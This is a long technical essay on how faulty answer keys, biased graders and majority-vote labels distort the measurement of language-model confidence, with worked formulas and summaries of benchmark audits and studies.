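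Sampling more outputs doesn't help with a wrong key, since all K are graded against the same key. Grader errors can average out in A, but only if the grader judges each output separately and its mistakes are independent. If such a grader rejects one right output in ten, A is about 0.9 on a question where every output is right. M depends on a single judgment of the majority answer, so it would be 0 one time in ten. Errors from a fixed rule that rejects one wording don't average out, because the rule rejects that wording every time.

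### Random errors and AUROC

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a simple result for label errors that have nothing to do with the answer. If each label flips with probability p, then

noisy AUROC = AUROC · (1 − 2p) + p.

A signal with an AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.80 · 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74 if one label in ten were wrong (p = 0.1). At p = 0.5 the labels are pure noise, so every signal scores 0.5.

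This formula is exact only when half of the answers are right. For the general case, let π be the share of right answers, f₁ the share of right answers that get a label of 0, and f₀ the share of wrong answers that get a label of 1. The share of answers with a label of 1 is then q = π(1 − f₁) + (1 − π)f₀. AUROC compares answers labelled 1 with answers labelled 0. Some of these pairs now contain two right answers or two wrong ones, which the signal can only order by chance, and in others the labels are the wrong way round. Adding up the cases gives

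noisy AUROC = 0.5 + (AUROC − 0.5) · π(1 − π)(1 − f₁ − f₀) / (q(1 − q)).

With π = 0.5 and both error rates equal to p, this reduces to the simpler formula. But if 90% of the answers are right, the same 10% of random flips lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.65, and if 96% are right, to 0.58. This is because, among 1,000 answers of which 900 are right, the flips label 90 right answers as wrong and leave 90 of the 100 wrong answers labelled wrong, so half of the answers labelled wrong are actually right. Label errors therefore distort confidence tests most when the model is nearly always right.

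Because the fraction in the formula is the same for every signal, random errors pull all AUROCs towards 0.5 in the same proportion, and with enough data the ranking stays the same. The differences shrink, however, so they are harder to detect in a small test. A gap of 0.04 between two signals becomes 0.032 when half of the answers are right and 0.020 when 90% are.

### Errors that depend on the answer

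The ranking is safe only if label errors are unrelated to the confidence signal, both among right answers and among wrong ones. Answer length is the best-documented reason this condition fails. Many studies have graded free-text answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the key, then calculates what fraction of each text's words the sequence covers. The score is the harmonic mean (F1) of the two fractions. A common rule accepts answers that score above 0.5.

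When the key is "12 October 1998", a grader that uses word-overlap F1 passes the wrong answer "12 October 1997", which shares two of three words with the key and scores 0.67. The right answer "The two governments signed the treaty on 12 October 1998 in Geneva" contains the whole key, but only three of its twelve words match, so it scores 0.40 and fails.

Now suppose one confidence signal reflects what the model knows and another mainly favours short answers.

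| Answer | True label | ROUGE-L label | Knowledge signal | Brevity signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Long and right | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Short and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **AUROC with true labels** | | | **1.00** | **0.75** |
| **AUROC with ROUGE-L labels** | | | **0.75** | **1.00** |

The grader's preference for short answers makes the worse signal look perfect.

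*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) found this effect in real evaluations. The study compared eight confidence methods under seven graders, with four models and four question-answering datasets. Several of the methods depend on length, most obviously the raw probability of the output, which falls with every token. Counting the tokens or characters in the answer was competitive with the proper methods under graders based on word overlap or text similarity, but came last under language-model graders.

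Four people also judged each of 450 answers. Language-model graders agreed with them most closely, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that checks only whether the answer contains the whole key. That version grades both treaty answers correctly, but a model could pass it by listing several dates.

Santilli and colleagues describe AUROC under unrelated errors as noisy but unbiased. This is true of comparisons between methods, but the AUROC values themselves move towards 0.5. They also warn against using the same language model as the grader and as part of the confidence method, because the two could then make the same mistakes.

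Length can be a real sign of correctness, so the grader isn't necessarily at fault when length predicts its labels well. Althoubi graded maths answers by comparing only the final number with the key, so the grader couldn't favour short text. Output length alone still had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500 in all eight model configurations, probably because harder problems take longer to work through. On multiple-choice tests, even this kind of grader isn't fully independent of length. Gemma-3-12B gave no valid option letter in 7% of its GPQA outputs, which tended to be longer and were counted as wrong.

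### Choosing the grader that suits the method

If graders rank methods differently, a researcher can improve a method's apparent rank by changing the grader. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* measured the size of this effect for 14 methods. For each method, it searched for the grader and settings that favoured that method, and counted how often the method then ranked among the top three. It compared this with the method's rank under an average of several language-model graders.

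| Method | Top three, averaged graders | Top three, most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods gained. The experiment shows what a deliberate search can achieve, but doesn't measure how often researchers search this way. Still, an honest researcher who tries three graders and reports the one with the clearest result is doing a milder version of the same thing.

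Language-model graders' judgments also vary with the prompt, the model and the run. With one grader, the standard deviation of a method's average AUROC could reach 0.04, about as large as many differences between methods. Using four graders roughly halved this deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further. The paper recommends computing the AUROC separately for each grader and averaging the results.

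Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between graders. If every grader compares the output with the same incomplete key, they can all reject the same valid answer. An extreme case in the paper is COLLIE, a test that asks for text meeting constraints such as a required number of words, so a valid output can have a completely different meaning from the reference text. A program can check the constraints exactly, but scores from most of the language-model graders produced a quite different ranking of the confidence methods than the program's check did.

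### A confidence rule chosen with the wrong labels

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, tested how much harm a bad grader does when a developer uses it to choose how a system reports confidence. Two models answered questions from three open-ended datasets and stated a confidence in each answer. The options were to report that number unchanged, to adjust it with a curve fitted to labelled answers, or to report the same constant for every answer. The labels used to fit the curve and choose an option came from exact match, which accepts an answer only if it equals a listed reference. The researchers fixed all the choices before people judged the held-out answers.

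On 141 held-out answers, the rules ranked in opposite orders under exact match and human judging. The table shows the Brier score of the chosen rules minus that of the unchanged confidence, so a negative number means the chosen rules did better.

| Held-out answers | Exact-match labels | Human labels and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 141, first study | −0.239 | +0.103 (0.033 to 0.166) |
| 144, repeat on new questions | −0.121 | +0.017 (−0.031 to 0.060) |

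The human judges accepted 115 of the 141 answers. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the 26 wrong answers, so the models' accuracy was 48% by exact match and 82% by the judges' labels. Rules fitted to the exact-match labels gave much lower confidence than the models' accuracy justified.

The effect of each grading error follows from the squares in the Brier score. For rules a and b that give an answer the confidences pₐ and p_b, a grader's label s in place of the human label Y changes the difference between their scores by

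−2(pₐ − p_b)(s − Y), averaged over the answers.

One right answer had a stated confidence of 1.00, which a fitted curve lowered to 0.72. With the human label of 1, the curve's squared error is 0.08 higher than that of the stated confidence (0.28² against 0). With the incorrect exact-match label of 0, it is 0.48 lower (0.72² against 1). The labelling error therefore shifts the difference by 0.56 in the curve's favour, which matches the formula. If both rules had given this answer the same confidence, the labelling error wouldn't have affected the choice between them.

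The harm is clearest in a system that shows only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8. Per 100 answers, the system showed 57.4 fewer right answers and only 7.8 fewer wrong ones with the chosen rules than with the unchanged confidence.

The repeat on new questions is much weaker evidence. The unchanged confidence again did slightly better under the human labels, but the interval for the difference includes zero unless the 32 answers in which the model declined to answer count as failures. In this study, unlike the work on length, the developer misjudged how high the confidence should be because of the labels. AUROC would hardly change, since a fitted curve that rises with the stated confidence keeps the answers in the same order apart from ties.

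### Graders that look beyond the key

A more flexible grader helps only partly. Feng and colleagues found that accepting any answer that contains a reference reduced the number of correct answers marked wrong from 48 to 19, but let through two of the 26 wrong answers. Language-model graders given only the answer key are limited by its gaps. Twenty-six answers from EVOUNA, a collection of older systems' answers, were wrong according to the references but right according to the annotators. Graders given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while graders also given retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

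The grader FactForm accepts an answer that matches the key and otherwise checks it against Wikipedia passages. It retrieves them using only the question, so a wrong answer can't affect the search. On new EVOUNA answers, its scores for right answers fell short of 1 by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.161 to 0.198 for language-model graders that were given only the references. But it gave wrong answers a higher average score, 0.073, than the strictest of those graders, which gave them 0.027. In the same sample, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA labels incorrect were factually right, while only about 4% of those it labels correct were wrong. Errors in reference labels therefore mostly lower the model's score, at least on open-ended questions of this kind.

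### Lucky guesses as label errors

Althoubi's limit on AUROC for multiple-choice tests is a special case of the general label-error formula. Here the true label is whether the model *knew* the answer, and the key label is a noisy version of it. A known answer always matches the key, so f₁ is 0. With four options, a uniformly random guess matches the key a quarter of the time, so f₀ is 0.25.

In the earlier example of Gemma-3-12B on GPQA Diamond (accuracy 0.386, limit 0.735), the model would know about 18 answers out of 100 and guess on the other 82, getting about 20 of those right. Lucky guesses would make up 53% of its right answers. By the general formula, its measured AUROC of 0.605 would correspond to 0.72 for telling known answers from guesses, which is a respectable signal. The converted figure is only a rough guide because it assumes even guessing.

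Luck matters much less when questions have more options. On the ten-option MMLU-Pro, the limits for the eight configurations lie between 0.980 and 0.992, compared with 0.735 to 0.927 on GPQA Diamond. The limit also rises with accuracy, so a signal's AUROC can improve from one model to the next only because the newer model guesses less.

### Questions with several right answers

Sampled outputs can disagree because a question has more than one correct answer, but self-consistency treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* gives the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Suppose that of 20 outputs, 12 name ibuprofen, six name acetaminophen and two are wrong. If the answer key lists only ibuprofen, 12 outputs are labeled correct. If it lists both drugs, 18 are.

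| Drugs in the key | C | A | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Ibuprofen only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Acetaminophen only | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

With both drugs in the key, A is higher than C, which can't happen when a question has one accepted answer. C can then be underconfident even against the key labels. (The paper gives the confidence as 0.3, because it rates the answer acetaminophen.)

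The 12,000 factual questions written to measure the effect each have one, two, four or six right answers. For example, a question might ask for a person who won a certain award between two given years. Experts checked the facts and filled in missing ones, so the answer key should be nearly complete. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B in percent.

| Number of right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
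|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rises by almost 14 points while agreement falls by more than 15. The labels are fine here, but agreement fails as a signal. On a test that mixes these questions, a low C can mean that the model is unsure or that it knows several answers, so the AUROC of agreement falls. Agreement falls by only 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of the model. The paper suggests that larger models alternate between more answers because they know more of them.

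P(True) and stated confidence change less because they rate a single answer, although both are far too high. The paper's remedy adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers, so two correct answers that are both likely produce high confidence together. This improved results on the mixed questions and kept calibration good on questions with one answer. However, the sum can't show whether the likely answers are all valid, so a model that alternates between two wrong answers would also get a high score.

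### What audits of answer keys have found

Errors in answer keys are common, even in tests written by experts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard original maths problems. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that Epoch expected most of the flags to be valid. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the corrections of 12 June addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. A similar share of the hardest tier was affected, with 19 of its original 50 problems corrected or removed. Models submit their answers to this test as program objects, not prose, so differences in wording can't explain so many errors.

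Ansari and colleagues separated the model's errors from errors in the test and the grader. For four of their six tests, the physicists checked only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt.

| Test | Failed questions checked | Faulty key or question | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
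| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault on only 12 of these 250 questions. Rule-based graders caused most of the errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions, the fault was nearly always in the test. The paper also cites a July 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse. According to the audit's title, about 30% of that exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

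Labels for simple trivia have fewer faults, but those faults still matter when measuring confidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, inspected every answer marked wrong in a test of two models on 100 TriviaQA questions. They accepted seven of these answers and dropped one disputed question, which raised accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for one model and from 88% to 91.9% for the other. Most of the grading errors came from differences in wording, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". In one case, the key wrongly gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles instead of eight.

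Meyer and colleagues point out that a correct, high-confidence answer mislabeled as wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. They also used the same matching rule to measure agreement between answers and to grade them. Such a rule counts "Hazell" and "James Hazell" as a disagreement and marks one of them wrong. The agreement score and the label then share an error, as they do when a signal and a grader both depend on length.

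A wrong answer key can also mislabel majority answers. Suppose that 100 questions have a C of at least 0.8 and the majority is right on 95 of them. If one in ten of the key's answers is wrong, about nine or ten correct majorities get a label of 0, and the measured number of confident errors rises from 5 to about 14. Ding found that GPT-4.1's large majorities on GPQA were wrong 48% of the time, and that figure also depends on the accuracy of GPQA's key.

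GPQA Diamond should have fewer wrong answer keys than most tests, because it includes only questions that two independent expert validators both answered correctly. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of question difficulty and model ability to look for suspicious labels in many tests. It treated every GPQA key as correct because people without the relevant expertise can't judge the questions, so its results don't measure how many are wrong.

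### When a confident majority contradicts the key

An auditor who can't check every question might start with those where a large majority of outputs gives the same answer and the key gives another. Suppose 5% of keys are wrong and, whether or not the key is sound, a large majority gives the right answer on 70% of questions and the same wrong answer on 10%. Out of 1,000 questions, 50 have a wrong key, and a large majority gives the right answer on 35 of those. Of the 950 questions with a sound key, a large majority gives a wrong answer on 95. The auditor would check about 130 questions and find at least 35 of the 50 wrong keys. Finding 35 by checking at random would take about 700 questions.

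Even so, the model is wrong in about three quarters of these conflicts. For a model that is often confidently wrong, an even smaller share of conflicts come from wrong keys. If 5% of GPQA's keys were wrong, then at the rates in Ding's audit, only about 6% of GPT-4.1's large majorities that contradict the key would be right. An auditor who checked those conflicts would find wrong keys at almost the same rate as one who checked questions at random.

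Audits have had mixed results. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on the Islamic scholarly tradition, used results from a trial run to flag 462 questions for expert review. The experts corrected 112 and found the other 350 sound. Only 12 of the corrections changed which option was correct in a multiple-choice question. Most changed a reference answer or a scoring rule.

Agreement between different models is somewhat better evidence than agreement between repeated outputs from one, but models share training data and can share mistakes. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, flagged 1,140 questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer against the key. It used the flag only to decide which questions to check. GPT-5.4 then compared 998 of them with authoritative sources such as security advisories. People reviewed 50 of its decisions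 and confirmed 46. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* found that on some GPQA questions, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on the same option against the key. The key could be wrong, but GPQA's wrong options were designed to look plausible, so the pattern could equally mean that they work as intended.

### Why correcting only the failures favours the model

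An audit of only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but never lower it. It misses every case in which the model matched a wrong key or happened to choose the intended reading of an ambiguous question.

Suppose a test has 70 sound questions and 30 ambiguous ones. Two equally good models each get 56 of the sound questions right. On the ambiguous ones, each matches the key half the time, independently of the other, so both score 71 out of 100. An auditor then checks only the first model's failures and removes the 15 ambiguous questions among them. The first model now scores 71 out of 85, or 84%. The second model matches the key on only about half of the 15 remaining ambiguous questions, so it scores about 75%. Removing all 30 ambiguous questions would have given both models 80%.

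The physics audit has this weakness on the four tests in the table. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 47.3% on 202 questions to 78.7% on the 116 that remained. Its number of right answers fell from about 96 to 91, so the rise came entirely from removing 86 questions, most of which had been marked wrong. Its lead over Anthropic's Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points. On PHYBench it went from last of three models to first, although its final lead was only 0.3 points and Ansari and colleagues had also replaced the grader. They acknowledge that the scores before and after refer to different sets of questions, but add that the model often solved the removed questions correctly.

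Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, avoids the selection because the physicists checked every problem, regardless of how the models had answered. They repaired 29 problems, removed one and kept the same grader. GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, Fable 5's from 53.5% to 85.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 50.5% to 78.1%. Faulty answer keys and questions had therefore lowered all three models' scores, and the large gains on the other tests can't all be due to selection. The repairs still required judgment, and the reviewers could see the models' responses, which may have influenced what they counted as a fault.

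To avoid checking every answer, an auditor can combine suspicious cases with a random sample of the rest. For their test of FactForm, Feng and colleagues labelled all 167 answers on which it disagreed with other graders, plus 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831. Each of the 233 counted for about 3.6 answers in the estimates. The annotators saw the question and the answer but not the key or any grader's score.

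## Using the majority answer as the label when there is no key

Checking an answer key takes experts, and many questions have no key. An evaluator can use the majority answer instead. The evaluator groups the K sampled answers by meaning, then gives outputs in the largest group an agreement label of 1 and the rest a label of 0.

A tie for the largest group makes the labels arbitrary. If ten outputs split 5 and 5, choosing the other answer reverses all ten labels. Large samples don't entirely prevent ties. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data and found ties in 7.5% of the AIME votes and 0.8% of the GPQA votes, although each vote had 50 outputs. Without a key there is no good way to break a tie, so it is safest to leave those questions unlabelled.

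### Grouping free text by meaning

Option letters and numbers can be grouped by checking whether they are equal. For free text, a common method uses a second model to test whether each of two answers implies the other, and groups them only if both do. A strict model may separate answers that most people would count as the same. For example, "in Ulm, Germany" implies "in Ulm", but the model may not treat "in Ulm" as implying "in Germany".

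Such mistakes can change the majority answer. Suppose six outputs give the right answer in three different wordings, two outputs each, and four give the same wrong answer in identical words. The right answer wins 6 to 4 if the evaluator groups outputs by meaning, but with exact string matching the wrong answer wins, with four outputs against two for each wording of the right one. The evaluator has no key to reveal the mistake.

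A language model can also read all the outputs and count how many share each meaning. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) used GPT-4.1 for both this and ordinary grading, with a different prompt for each task.

| | Truth prompt | Agreement prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What GPT-4.1 receives | The question, the correct answer and one output | All the sampled outputs and the number of the selected one |
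| What it has to decide | Whether the output matches the correct answer | Whether the selected output belongs to the largest group |
| Resulting label | Key label | Agreement label |

The agreement prompt leaves out the question and includes the instruction "Ignore truthfulness; focus only on meaning frequency." If all ten outputs state the same falsehood, the right reply is "yes" to the agreement prompt but "no" to the truth prompt.

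Oh and Lee used both prompts to compare ways of choosing one of ten outputs. Their method, LSC, picks the output whose internal representation is closest to those of the others. Universal Self-Consistency has the model read all ten and pick the most consistent one. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Method | Chosen output is in the largest group | Chosen output is true |
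|---|---|---|
| One output, no selection | 77.4% | 48.0% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 86.5% | 50.6% |
| LSC | 94.1% | 48.8% |

LSC found the majority more often, but the outputs chosen by Universal Self-Consistency were slightly more often true. The same happened with the smaller Llama model, though not with Qwen3-8B. Oh and Lee think that Universal Self-Consistency sometimes gains accuracy by reasoning its way to a better answer than the majority's. An evaluator who had only agreement labels would count those improvements as mistakes. (The differences in truth are small, and an appendix gives much higher truth scores for LSC on the same test, so comparisons are only safe within one table.)

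### Which labels are wrong

We assume for now that the grouping is sound and that each question has one right answer. The agreement labels then match the key labels whenever the majority is right, as in the ten-vote example. When the majority is wrong, the outputs fall into three groups.

| Output | Share of the K outputs | Agreement label | Key label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority answer, which is wrong | C | 1 | 0 |
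| Gives the right answer | A | 0 | 1 |
| Gives some other wrong answer | 1 − C − A | 0 | 0 |

The two labels match only in the last row, so the share of correct labels is 1 − C − A. Suppose six of ten outputs give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer and three give other wrong answers. Then C is 0.6, A is 0.1 and only the last three outputs have correct labels. An evaluator who trusted the labels would report 60% accuracy on this question, when the true figure is 10%.

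The share of incorrect labels on a wrong majority is C + A, so it grows with agreement:

| Majority answer (wrong) | Right answer | Other wrong answers | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 of 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 10 |

Over a whole test, questions with high agreement can still have more accurate labels, because their majorities are usually wrong less often. Suppose that half of the majorities are wrong at C = 0.6 and a fifth at C = 0.9, with A = 0.1 whenever the majority is wrong. Then 35% of the labels are incorrect at the lower level of agreement and 20% at the higher one. But at the higher level, every label is incorrect on the fifth of the questions where the majority is wrong.

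In the earlier six-question example, only 33 of the 60 outputs are right by the first key, but 45 get an agreement label of 1. Twenty of the 27 wrong outputs get a 1 and eight of the 33 right ones get a 0, so 28 labels are incorrect.

In Ding's audit, about 37% of GPT-4.1's GPQA entries had a wrong majority answer with a C of at least 0.8. At least 80% of the agreement labels on those entries would be wrong, so at least 29% of all the model's GPQA outputs would be mislabeled.

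### Why more samples don't help

Errors in agreement labels, like those from a wrong key, don't average out as more outputs are sampled, because all the labels for a question depend on one majority answer. If the model gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right answer with probability 0.1, about 70% of the labels will be wrong, whether there are ten outputs or 1,000.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues tested whether wrong majorities in real data behave this way. For each question, they estimated how often the model gave each wrong answer, using only the other runs on that question. They then simulated independent votes at those rates and compared the resulting wrong majorities with the real ones. In five open models, each run four times per question with 32 votes per run, the simulated majorities were about as large as the real ones in all ten combinations of model and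 test. A wrong majority in these models is therefore mostly what independent draws produce when the most likely answer is wrong.

In Ding's GPT-4.1 data, the simulated majorities were 81% to 93% of the real size on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The most likely wrong answer may have differed between the runners' prompts. When the preferences were allowed to vary between runs, the simulated majorities on AIME became larger than the real ones. The comparison can't separate the effect of the model family from that of the prompts.

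The dependence on C also rules out the previous section's correction for random label errors, because the errors here favour any signal that rises with agreement.

### Questions with more than one right answer

When a question has several right answers, agreement labels can be wrong even if the majority is right. In the headache example, 6 of the 20 outputs named acetaminophen. They would be labeled 0 although they are right, so 30% of the labels would be wrong.

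*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) studies number sequences that several rules can continue. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 under one rule and 15 under another. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 almost always gave alternative correct continuations a higher probability than any incorrect one. If an evaluator sampled that model repeatedly, many of the minority answers would probably be right, but agreement labels would mark them all as errors.

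### Errors that every sample repeats

The worst case for agreement labels is a question on which every output gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a self-consistent error. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If the first answer was wrong, they classed the error as self-consistent when all 15 others meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

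Tan and colleagues built two test sets to see how well existing signals detect each kind of error, one with only self-consistent errors and the other with only inconsistent ones. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and an equal number of right ones. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Semantic entropy measures how widely the sampled answers spread over different meanings. The probe is a small network that they trained on the model's internal activations, using answers labeled with the answer key.

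| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.4608 | 0.8820 |
| Token probabilities | 0.6325 | 0.8192 |
| P(True) | 0.6251 | 0.7625 |
| Probe | 0.7917 | 0.9249 |
| Probe that also uses a second model | 0.8659 | 0.9408 |

Semantic entropy collapses almost entirely because of how self-consistent errors are defined. These errors have no disagreement among their samples, so a right answer can tie with them but can't show less disagreement. If the entropy came from the same samples as the definition, the AUROC could not exceed 0.5. Two of the study's eight values, 0.52 and 0.54, are slightly higher, so the calculations must differ somewhere. The results for token probabilities, P(True) and the probe are more informative. All three did worse on self-consistent errors, although they don't measure agreement between samples and the definition doesn't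 force their scores down.

Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger Qwen and Llama models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. As such models improve, agreement labels therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Some models make these errors a good deal more often than others. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) resampled answers to FinQA, a test of calculations from financial reports, eight times at temperature 0.7. The table adds two rates calculated from the paper's figures.

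| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 69.9% | 60.1% |
| Unanimous answers | 82% | 36% |
| Unanimous and wrong | 19% | 5% |
| Unanimous answers that were wrong | 23% | 14% |
| Wrong answers that were unanimous | 63% | 13% |

Qwen was the more accurate model, but its unanimous answers were less reliable.

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), a study of the American law school admission test, describes leading models' errors as deterministic, with the wrong answer typically chosen in all five samples. Its results for GPT-5 only partly support this. On 77 questions, voting changed nothing. On a larger set of 1,037, a single output was right 97.3% of the time and a vote of five 99.0%. The vote corrected 18 of about 28 wrong first answers and changed no correct answers to wrong ones.

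On hard questions, labels based on unanimous answers can be wrong more often than right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied medical questions with eight candidate answers each. On the expert-level test MedXpertQA, the first-round answers were unanimous for 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of those unanimous answers were wrong.

Asking each question again with retrieved documents that argue against the unanimous answer can detect unanimous wrong answers without a key, but only some of them. In the paper's experiments, this changed the majority for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers, depending on the test, and for 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. Telling the model to play devil's advocate, without documents, changed none of 746 answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1.0% of the wrong ones. The documents seem to work because they add information from outside the model, which repeated sampling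 can't do.

### Reordering the options and rewording the question

On multiple-choice questions, a model's sampled answers can agree because the model is biased toward a position in the list. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter. He drew 50 outputs per question with the options in their original order and 50 more in each of two random orders.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
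|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, original order | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Majority accuracy, shuffled | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Questions with the same majority content in every order | 35% | 56% |
| Majority answers at position D | about 16% | about 15% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that position matters. When only the order changed, mini's majority moved to a different answer on 65% of the questions, so the agreement label for the same content would often have flipped.

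The drop in mini's accuracy is harder to interpret. It could be chance, since the intervals overlap (0.35 to 0.65 before shuffling, 0.19 to 0.41 after), or something about the original order may have helped the model. A general reluctance to choose D would not explain it, because the right answers were spread evenly over the four letters in the original order and random shuffling keeps them even on average.

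An evaluator can reduce the effect by shuffling the options for each sample and counting votes by the content of the chosen option. Suppose a model always picks the second option when it doesn't know the answer. With a fixed order, C is 1. With a new order for each sample, the votes spread over all four answers and C falls towards 0.25, so the labels no longer look trustworthy.

Reordering the options doesn't reveal an error when a model picks the same wrong answer in any order. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 200 questions from each of four financial tests. They compared the answer to each original question with the answers to three variants, using ten kinds of change such as reordered options, paraphrases, translations and added irrelevant text. Each model answered each version once, so this differs from sampling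 the same prompt repeatedly. With reordered options, GPT-5.5 gave consistent but wrong answers in 4.4% of cases and Claude in 5.3%.

The table pools all ten kinds of change and both models. The consistency score is 1 when the answers are identical and falls as they spread out.

| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

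Inconsistent answers were wrong nearly six times as often as consistent ones. But consistent answers still accounted for 60% of the errors, because they made up about 90% of all answers. Keeping only the consistent answers would have lowered the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

The paper's finding that the rate of consistent errors hardly depends on the threshold is weaker than it appears. With four answers to a multiple-choice question, a split of 3 and 1 scores only 0.59 on the paper's formula, so every threshold from 0.6 to 1 requires all four answers to agree.

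It also reports that 942 of the consistent errors (77.7%) were identical across all variants. The three multiple-choice tests produced exactly 942 consistent errors, and FinQA, where the answers are free-form, produced the other 271. The percentage therefore probably reflects how the paper compared free-form answers, and is weak evidence of how persistent the errors were.

### Voting across different models

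If models make different mistakes, a vote across several of them should give better labels than repeated samples from one. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 20% of the time. The majority is wrong 10.4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same errors.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors are shared, so that all three models are wrong on 10% of the questions, and that their errors on the rest are independent. The majority is then wrong 13.1% of the time. The vote still helps, but the three models are unanimous in about three quarters of the cases where the majority is wrong.

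Ding measured how often models share errors by comparing GPT-4.1's majority answers with those of three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. For each pair of models, he counted the questions both got wrong and how often they chose the same wrong option. Models prefer some letters to others, so the rate of matches expected by chance may differ from the one in three that three wrong options would suggest. Ding therefore estimated the chance rate by shuffling the wrong answers between questions, which keeps each model's letter preferences.

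| Claude model | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Observed rate | Expected by chance | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 15 | 10 | 67% | 31% | 0.003 |
| Sonnet | 14 | 10 | 71% | 38% | 0.005 |
| Opus | 12 | 6 | 50% | 27% | 0.07 |

The numbers are small, but all three rates are well above chance. The shared errors also had high agreement within each model, so filtering out answers with low C would have kept most of these errors. All four models were wrong on six of the 46 questions. On one of these, every model answered D and the key was B, though the key could be wrong.

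A much larger comparison by Kim and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Tang and colleagues, supports this. Across more than 350 language models, two models gave the same answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

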